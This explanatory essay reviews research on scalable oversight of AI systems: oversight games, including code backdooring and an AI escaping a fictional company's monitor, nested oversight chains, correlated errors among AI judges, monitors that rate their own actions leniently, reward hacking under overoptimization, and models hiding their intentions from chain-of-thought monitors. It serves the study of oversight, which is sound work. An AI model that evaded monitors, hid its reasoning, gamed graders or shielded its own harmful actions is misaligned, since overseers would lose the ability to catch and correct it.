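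The team, at MIT, treated each check as a game between an overseer (the "Guard") and a system trying to get past it (the "Houdini"). Models played in both roles and got a separate rating for each, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer has rating E_G and the overseen system has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

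A rating in one game is not the same as general ability. For general ability the team used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They proposed that skill at a game, E, depends on general ability, g, in three stretches:

E = E₁ when g is at most g₁

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

E = E₂ when g is at least g₂

Below g₁, a player can't play at all, and a small gain in general ability doesn't help, as with a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, there is nothing left to learn, as with two perfect players at tic-tac-toe. Engels and colleagues tested this on a game in which players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. All three ranges appeared in the results, though some of the weaker models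 deviated from the line.

The next four games were closer to oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden killer. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Backdoor Code, a model changes a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input, and the overseer has to flag the change. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five rounds and decides whether the AI escaped.

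| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen system's skill as general ability rises | Chance that the best chain holds across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, and faster than the killer's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Almost flat, from a higher start | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

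When two systems differ by 400 points in general ability, people would prefer the stronger one's answer about 10 times out of 11. Each percentage is the product of the overseer's chances of winning at every link, using the number of links that gives the best result.

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than no oversight, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. It is by far the highest rate in the table, but random players almost never win the other three games. The chances of successful oversight generally fall as the gap widens. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team's shorter summary of the work, puts them close to zero for gaps beyond about 1,000 points, while the paper has Debate levelling off near 50%.

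In three of the four games, the overseer gains more from extra general ability than the system does, so in the long run oversight gets easier as both sides improve together. But a chain has to start with the overseers that exist now, and it can fail at its early links before this advantage builds up. In Backdoor Code, the fourth game, overseers start ahead, so two links do better than one for moderate gaps, but the systems improve faster, and a single link is best for wide gaps.

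In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their altered programs worked as the rules required. Among the programs that worked, the stronger models' changes were no harder to spot than the weaker models'. So the game gave little evidence that general ability makes a model better at hiding things from an overseer, at least over the range of ability the team tested.

The models listed in the summary covered a narrow range, from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The figures for a 400-point gap come from extending straight lines past the data, which assumes that neither side reaches the plateau predicted by the team's theory. The models all date from before the middle of 2025, and newer systems are much more capable.

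Engels and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the games. They tried only one line-up of players in Mafia. Debate assumes that the two debaters oppose each other rather than working together to fool the judge. The altered programs were often obvious to a human reader, and real attacks can spread across several files. In Wargames, playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping. The result may also depend on the kind of story the narrating model tends to write, because it hardly changed when the team adjusted the rules to try to make stronger systems win more often. In all four games, the models cheated because a prompt told them to. Training them to cheat might have made them better at it, but the team couldn't retrain the many models that only their developers can alter.

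### Why splitting the gap helps and then hurts

The formula for a whole chain is most useful for showing when extra links are worth having. Take the simplest case, in which a point of general ability adds one point of skill to both the overseer and the overseen system. Let A be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, D the gap between their ratings in the game, and n the number of equal links. Then

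chance that the whole chain holds = (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))^(−n)

In one example, Engels and colleagues set A = 500 and D = 300 and give two as the best number of links. The percentages below are calculated from the formula.

| Links | General gap at each link | System's lead in the game at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
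| 2 | 250 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 125 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 50 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

With one link, the overseer faces a system 300 points better at the game and usually loses. Adding an intermediate system cuts that lead to 50 points in each game and nearly triples each overseer's chance of winning, to 42.9%. Both overseers have to win, so the chain's chance is 42.9% × 42.9%, or 18.4%, a small gain over one link. A third link cuts the lead by only another 83 points, which isn't enough to offset the risk of losing a third game.

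In this example, an overseer beats a system of equal ability 76% of the time, because it has a lead of A − D = 200 points. Adding links narrows the ability gap at each one, which raises each link's success rate towards 76% but never above it. Each added link is also another chance to fail, and even at 76% per link, the chance that every link succeeds soon becomes small.

Calculus gives the exact point at which splitting stops paying. Write q for 10^((D − A + A/n)/400), the odds against the overseer at each link. Raising n helps as long as

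(q/(1 + q)) × (A × ln 10)/(400n) > ln(1 + q)

The left side is the benefit of a narrower gap at every link, and the right side is the loss from adding another link that can fail. In the example, the benefit at n = 1 is 2.44 and the loss is 1.89, so a second link is worth adding. At n = 2, the benefit is 0.82 and the loss is 0.85, so the best number of links is two.

Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is always best when an overseer and a system of the same ability are evenly matched. If D and A are both 500, for example, one link holds 5.3% of the time and two links hold 3.7% of the time (arithmetic). At the other extreme, where overseers have a huge advantage, the best number of links approaches A × ln 10/400, or one link for every 174 points of general ability. Between these extremes, a chain can raise the chance of success from about 5% to about 95% in some of their calculations.

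For the 500-point chain to hold 99% of the time with three links, each link must hold 99.67% of the time, even though the system is 167 points more able than its overseer. The formula can be used to calculate that an overseer with enough of an advantage to do this would lose only about one game in 780 against a system of its own ability, compared with nearly one in four in the worked example. Even 99% is far short of the standards for aircraft and reactors that the team cites.

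The developer would probably have to repeat the exercise with every new generation of systems. If each attempt has a probability p of ending in permanent loss of control, and attempts come at intervals of τ, then

chance of still being in control after time t = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

Engels and colleagues call p the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who according to an apocryphal story estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If p were 5% and developers started a new chain every four months, their chance of still being in control would fall to half in about four and a half years (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5). The interval matters as much as the failure rate. With one new chain a year, the same fall would take more than 13 years.

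### What the product assumes

Multiplying the figures for each link is correct if each figure is the chance that the link holds given that every earlier one has held. The team instead ran each game separately and multiplied the results as if they were independent. If the links in the two-link example each held 42.9% of the time but depended on one another, the chain could hold anywhere between 0% and 42.9% of the time (arithmetic). It would hold 42.9% of the time if the links always succeeded or failed together, and never if one link failed whenever the other succeeded.

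Systems from one developer are likely to share blind spots. This would push the true figure above 18.4%, because when links tend to fail together, more chains have no failures. But the failures would be harder to notice, since a fault that gets past one overseer would probably get past the later ones too. Engels and colleagues say only that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink, and they leave simulating a whole chain to later work.

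The formula also assumes that intermediate systems exist at convenient levels of ability. A developer can choose how much computing power to use, but it can't choose exactly how able the resulting system will be, and a change in training method could produce a jump. If the one intermediate system in the example were 100 points above the first overseer and 400 below the final system, the chain would hold 15.4% of the time (arithmetic), hardly better than with no intermediate system. When a jump is too large, the developer could train a system in between, but it would be paying for a system it needs only to check another, and a competitor might skip that step.

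Smaller steps may not help if lying is easier than detecting lies. A more intelligent person often can't tell whether a less intelligent one is telling the truth about something private, such as what they intend. If the same is true of AI systems, an overseer's equals, or even weaker systems, could deceive it. A − D would then be zero or negative, and smaller steps would only add chances to fail. The overseer might compensate with resources the system lacks, such as access to the system's internal activity, so whether smaller steps help is partly an empirical question about overseers' tools.

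### From checked work to a trusted builder

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that after an overseer wins, a system as capable as the one it beat can be trusted to oversee the next game. In Backdoor Code, the overseer wins by catching a system that tampered with a program, and in Wargames by containing a system that tried to escape. Before trusting such a system, a real developer would have to retrain it until it was no longer disposed to cheat, and then establish that the retraining had worked. The formula has no term for either step, although together they are the hardest part of the problem when a system hides its aims.

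Even a perfect record under inspection shows only that a system does good work on the kinds of tasks people checked. Building or approving a more capable system is a different kind of task, and a system has much more to gain from cheating on it, because a successor with the wrong aims would pass them on to every system further up the chain. AI systems are beginning to share in this work, since Claude already writes and reviews much of Anthropic's code.

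How much a clean record proves depends on how a bad system would have behaved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system would sabotage its successor. If such a saboteur would fail each of five independent checks half the time, passing all five reduces the chance to about 0.35%. But if it would do its ordinary work honestly until it had the chance to build the successor, the chance stays at 10% however many checks of that work it passes.

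Defenders of chains reply by separating control from trust. An overseer controls a system if it can stop the system from doing harm, whatever the system's goals. It trusts a system if it relies on that system to do right when the system could do otherwise. At each link, the overseer starts with control, while the new system works on tasks the overseer can still check. It ends with trust, when the new system helps to create the next one. On this view, the people at the bottom never control the system at the top, but they don't need to, because they trust the first system, which trusts the next, and so on up the chain. This fairly describes what a chain would achieve if it worked, but it doesn't explain how an overseer gets from control to trust, which is what the objection was about.

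A more practical answer is to limit what each system may build. In LessWrong's *AGI Chaining*, another version of the reference entry on Armstrong's proposal, each AI improves only a copy of itself, so that creator and successor understand each other. Small changes to a familiar design should be easier to inspect than a new one, which would give an honest overseer a better chance of finding sabotage. But a dishonest overseer would understand its copy equally well and could approve it anyway. The limit therefore helps against mistakes and successors that go wrong by accident, but does little about a builder that has already gone wrong.

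The developer could also have an older, better-tested system inspect the successor, so that the builder isn't the only judge. In the four-link example, an overseer two places down the chain would face a gap of 250 points instead of 125, so it would win 42.9% of its games instead of 60.6% (arithmetic). This check is weaker, but a corrupted builder doesn't carry it out. Overseers further down the chain are less capable, but the developer can trust their honesty more.

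*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* goes further and does not require any one system to be trustworthy. It argues that interactions among several very capable systems can suppress deception even if each is imperfectly aligned, making the group as a whole trustworthy. In a chain, this would mean putting several systems at each link, with some building and others looking for faults. If three overseers each missed a flaw 20% of the time and their misses were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time, but if they all missed the same flaws, the figure would stay at 20%.

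## Overseers that make the same mistakes as the system they check

Two models can easily miss the same flaws without any coordination or intent to deceive. If both learned from the same web pages that an insecure way of storing passwords is acceptable, one will write it and the other will mistakenly approve it.

The value of a second overseer depends on φ, the correlation between the two overseers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each overseer misses a share p of the problems, then

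chance that both miss a problem = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

For two overseers that each miss 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Problems that both miss | Share of the first overseer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second overseer catches fewer than half of the problems that the first missed. A developer who assumed the two were independent would have expected it to catch nine in ten. At the same correlation, each overseer would have to miss only about 2% of problems for the share missed by both to fall to 1%.

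The same calculation applies to a single overseer and the system it checks. Suppose the system gets 10% of cases wrong and the overseer, working alone, would also get 10% wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overseer would be wrong in 55% of the cases the system gets wrong.

### Why models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

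Shared developers and architectures explain some of this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. But models also agreed more on their errors when both were more accurate, regardless of who built them. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair (calculated from the regression).

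*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three reasons why models from different companies would make the same mistakes. Developers train on much the same public internet, they tune their models on human feedback in similar ways, and nearly all of them use the transformer architecture. As evidence, the paper reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions. But it measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which inflates the correlations because every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The three causes are plausible, but these correlations are weak evidence for them.

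### CAPA, a measure of shared mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor guide to similarity, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* therefore introduces CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the average, over all questions, of

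p₁(a) × p₂(a) + p₁(b) × p₂(b) + …

where p₁(a) is the probability that the first model gives to option a. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

chance agreement = P₁ × P₂ + (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the right option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two models that are always certain of their answers and each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

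CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike the simpler measure it builds on. It also uses the models' probabilities, so it counts two models as close if one leans 51 to 49 towards an option and the other leans 51 to 49 against it.

The team used CAPA to test whether judges favour models like themselves. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held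 constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy leaves unexplained.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. Such a judge accepts any wrong answer that it shares, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks them down wherever they are right and it is wrong. An overseer that checks a more capable system against what it would have done itself will therefore raise false alarms when the system does better than it would have, and approve the mistakes they share.

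*Great Models Think Alike* tested whether this problem grows with capability by sorting 130 models into five bands by accuracy and comparing each with models in its band from other developers. More capable models had more similar errors. This pattern held in all 14 subjects of one benchmark and most tasks of another, and question difficulty explained little of it. The paper acknowledges that it relies on multiple-choice tests and doesn't prove that similarity causes the judges' favouritism. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The trend has probably continued in the much stronger systems released since, but this is a guess.

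Similarity also limits what a weak supervisor can teach a strong model. In the paper's weak-to-strong experiments, the strong model gained less on tasks where it was more similar to its supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between the two models.

### Nine judges worth two

A developer might hope that a large panel would average the shared mistakes away. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. Kohli then worked out how many independent judges the panel was worth:

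effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

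Ambiguous sentences could explain some of this, since nine models might sensibly agree on a reading that most of the crowd rejected. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the crowd agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with clear right answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. In its repeated samples of 100 comparisons between two sets of outputs, a statistical test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time, while a test that counted each comparison only once did so 52% of the time. A developer using the first test could conclude that a new version of its system was safer when the evidence was too weak to tell.

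### Monitors that go easy on themselves

The most similar overseer a system can have is itself. Coding agents often review their own changes, and the simplest way to arrange this is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the review by having ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions in three layouts. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In the second, the model rated the action in the same reply that produced it, and in the third, it rated the action in answer to a follow-up question.

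The tasks included fixing real software bugs, where the project's own tests showed whether a fix worked, and handling a company's email under pressure to leak documents. In another task, the team planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure, and kept only the cases where it complied, so a good reviewer should have rejected every change. In one of these settings, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure change when the layout implied that the change was its own. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

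For bug fixes, the team reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same reply as the fix. GPT-5 ranked about one pair in 100 wrongly in a new conversation and about one in nine in the same reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for fixes that didn't work.

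Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect. The leniency was strongest when the model had itself just produced the action. When the team inserted another model's code into the conversation as though the reviewer had written it, the effect was usually weak or absent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 in both of the lenient layouts when rating GPT-5's fixes. That comparison changes the reviewer as well as the authorship, but when the team paired every reviewer with every author, the inflated ratings were again concentrated where the two were the same model.

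This is why a static test can overrate a self-monitor. A developer testing one will usually collect a fixed set of good and bad actions, many written by people or other models, and paste them into the monitor's prompt. The monitor does well, and the developer sets the rating below which an action is blocked. In use, the monitor rates actions it has just taken, and it rates the bad ones higher than it did in the test, so more of them clear the threshold. To reveal this problem, the test has to let the monitor act first and then rate what it did.

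The bias wasn't fully consistent. It appeared even in 200 computer-use scenarios that the monitors hadn't produced themselves, and some models became harsher when Khullar and colleagues falsely attributed essays to them. The researchers used short, simple tasks and can't say how large the effect would be in an agent's long working session. They point out that the bias looks much like collusion, in which one model deliberately shields another, although these models were very unlikely to be scheming.

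Moving the review to a new conversation is easy and seems to have been enough for GPT-5's bug fixes, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, always in a new conversation and without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models', with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. With those odds ratios, a checker that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

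### What a different overseer adds

The obvious remedy is to use another developer's model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured each checker by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker shares the system's blind spots and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain drops to 9 percentage points.

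Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a check by another model in the same family, and most from a check by a model in a different family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the system's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own, perhaps because such models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 checked its work in 96% of its outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5.

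This result and that of Kohli's panel are probably both right, even though the developer hardly mattered in the panel. Pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, pairs from different companies averaged 0.39, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. In the example of two overseers that each miss 10%, these correlations imply that replacing a model from the same company with an average one from another company would cut joint misses only from 4.9% to 4.5%. Lu and colleagues' comparison, however, includes models grading themselves, and much of the benefit comes from ending that. When the checker is already a different model, knowing who developed it does little to predict how much its errors will differ.

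Measuring the correlation between models' errors is safer than relying on their company labels. The least similar pair in Kohli's panel had a correlation of 0.16, which would bring the joint misses down to 2.4%. Models with different labels may also be related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although nobody has publicly stated any connection between them. Picking the most accurate model from each company isn't safe either. When Kohli did that, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes, because the best judges failed on the same hard items.

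A developer could instead train a different kind of model itself. Changing the random seed is not enough, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. *Great Models Think Alike* compared Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer, with models from the Llama and Mistral families, and did the same for Falcon's transformer:

| Comparison with Llama and Mistral models | CAPA before instruction tuning | CAPA after instruction tuning |
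|---|---|---|
| Falcon's transformer | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Falcon Mamba | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

The paper found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made models from different developers several times more similar. It concludes that a new architecture may not be enough to increase diversity. That seems a little too pessimistic given its figures, since the tuned Mamba model was less than half as similar to other developers' models as the tuned transformer was. But this is only one small model, and every overseer needs some tuning to be usable.

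Human reviewers share fewer mistakes with models than other models do, and fewer with each other. In Kohli's data, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison is somewhat biased towards people, since a human majority also defined the right answers. People are too slow to check everything, so someone has to choose which cases they review. In the main experiment, reviewing only the cases on which the nine models disagreed would have covered about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have meant reading 68% of the cases. The other 29 errors were in cases on which every model agreed, and only a random check of those would find them. If 1% of unanimous approvals were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one wrong approval, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance, though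 the reviewer would still have to recognise the error.

Spot checks also show how far to trust the automated overseer, and Kim and colleagues recommend estimating its error rate separately for each system it judges. An overseer that is no more capable than the system it judges can save only a limited amount of human work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, in this case, statistical correction can at most halve the amount of verified data needed.

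Simple rules, such as a block on connections to unapproved addresses or a requirement that code pass its tests, don't depend on what a model learned in training. They miss whatever their writers failed to foresee, but there is little reason for those gaps to match a model's. None of these studies measured how much a rule adds to a model's check, but Lu and colleagues show where rules are most likely to work. Checking added most on puzzles such as sudoku, where a short program can confirm an answer, and on mathematics. It added less on questions of fact, where the checker needs nearly the same knowledge as the system.

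### Difference and control

Developers often have the least control over the overseers that differ most from the system. A developer can retrain its own model, read its internal activity and keep using the version it tested. It usually can't retrain a rival's model or read its internal activity, and the supplier may replace that model with a version whose errors are more like the system's. The developer would also have to send confidential work to a competitor. A human expert brings different knowledge but can refuse an instruction or resign. This problem is separate from the competence-control trade-off, because it arises even between two overseers of equal ability.

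Simple rules largely avoid this problem, since a rule can be both unlike the system and entirely under the developer's control, but they cover only what someone can specify in advance. For everything else, a developer might use copies of its own model and give them different information, such as the system's code to one and a record of the system's network activity to another. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of variety, along with separate authority for each overseer, but it is a conceptual paper with no experiments. The two copies would still share gaps in knowledge, but the network record might expose a mistake that looks harmless in the code.

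A developer's control over an overseer can also reduce the differences that made the overseer useful. A developer that buys two different models and then trains both on the same list of past incidents teaches them to look for the same things. Each may get better at catching those incidents, but they may also become more likely to miss the same new problems.

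## Overseers whose verdicts train the system

If a code reviewer's verdicts also train the system that wrote the code, approving a bad change both lets that change through and teaches the system to write more like it. An overseer's blind spots then affect what the system does as well as what the developer finds out about it.

### From principles to scores

Training against an overseer usually works like this:

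1. The developer collects judgements of which of two outputs is better, either from people or from an AI judge that applies written principles.
2. A reward model learns to predict those judgements and can then score any output.
3. The system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.
4. The system comes to produce whatever scores well, which is what the developer wanted only as far as the reward model has learned it.

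In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used AI for much of the judging. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would therefore help with harmful requests. The model criticised its own answers against one of about ten written principles and rewrote them, and the team trained it on the rewritten versions. It then produced pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a language model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted one of the principles. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, but no person labelled any answer as harmful. They then used the reward model's scores to train the system by reinforcement learning.

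Training on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of labels, and faults in them were slow to correct. In Anthropic's earlier work, paid raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the model learned to be evasive and sometimes stayed that way for the rest of the conversation. With written principles, the developer can reword a sentence and have the AI judge everything again. Raters preferred the new system to the ones trained on human labels of harm, though they were instructed to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which the new method was designed to produce. Bai and colleagues also said that supervising systems beyond human level this way would require the supervisor to become more capable along with the system and stay aligned with the developer's aims, and a developer can't assume either.

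By 2026 the AI judge had become a "grader", a language model that reads the transcript of an attempted task and gives it a score that feeds into the system's reward. Some systems now also use written principles themselves. In what OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the system learns to read and reason about a set of rules before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a test of this method with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The two organisations counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. Training on rules against scheming cut the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% in the o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautions that the models may have become better at recognising tests. If so, the figures overstate how much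 their behaviour would improve outside tests.

### How quality rises and then falls

A system that trains for long enough on an imperfect score will find outputs that score well but aren't good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized a system for high scores from a small reward model, the quality of its outputs, as measured by the large one, first rose and then fell.

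The simplest way to push is best-of-n selection, in which the system writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method the results fitted

true quality = d(a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers differ from what the system would otherwise write. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how quickly that improvement diminishes. Quality is measured in standard deviations from the starting system's average.

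If a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and selecting any further makes the answers worse than if the developer had never used the reward model.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 196 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

These coefficients are illustrative, and nobody could run the experiments in the last two rows. The real experiment went up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, so the larger run was a proper test of it.

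Reinforcement learning can move a system much further, because each update starts where the last one ended. The fitted form for reinforcement learning was d(a − b log d), which falls more gently after its peak. Quality returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the ones the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where more words help. Random error alone isn't enough to explain the fall. If the reward model's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then half of any apparent gain is real, and quality keeps rising however hard the developer selects.

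Larger reward models had a smaller b. In the example, halving b would move the peak to d = 10 and double the best achievable quality to 5. The size of the system being trained made less difference. Systems with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with nearly the same gap between the reward model's score and true quality. This is mildly encouraging for the use of weak overseers, but the team tried only these two sizes and thought neither system could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warn that the formulas may not hold for systems that can. METR has since concluded that the AI agents that attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a scorer worked.

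The experiment also leaves out mistakes in the human judgements. Because of such mistakes, a system could reach the peak of a curve like this one and still be very good at something people only thought they wanted. Recursive reward modelling tries to reduce these mistakes by giving the raters AI help.

### Later measurements

A developer can also train a system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is better than the evidence for its exact shape. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking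 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists excessive length, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning, so a developer who corrects for length still has other faults to deal with.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons made the reward model harder to exploit, but they had no neat rule for how much harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They argue from a mathematical model that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

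√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. To test the part about M, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained much smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each, they chose from up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true quality reached at any point.

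The peak closely followed √log M, which grows by only 40% over that range while the amount of data grows 500-fold. The exact law is less certain than the slow growth, because log M, which almost doubles over the same range, fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model (R² = 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M). When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fit was looser but the pattern remained. Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences or train a system on the scores, so their law is untested in the setting where developers would apply it.

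### Training and detecting with the same overseer

Suppose a developer has a monitor that is good at spotting cheating, and also uses it in training by penalising the system whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Alarms will become rarer, but the developer won't know whether the system has stopped cheating or has started cheating in ways the monitor misses.

A milder version of the problem arises even if the monitor never supplies a reward. Suppose 10% of training runs would produce a system that cheats, and the monitor catches 80% of those systems with no false alarms. If the developer discards every flagged run and starts again, about 2.2% of the systems it keeps will cheat (0.02 ÷ 0.92). This is a large improvement and probably worth having, but running the monitor again would not help, because it has already cleared the remaining cheats. Training on the monitor's verdicts applies the same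 selection pressure at every update, and it can also produce new ways of cheating that no run would have started with.

The conflict matters most for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. But a model penalised in training for the intentions it writes down can learn to hide them while continuing the behaviour, as The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reported of OpenAI's experiments.

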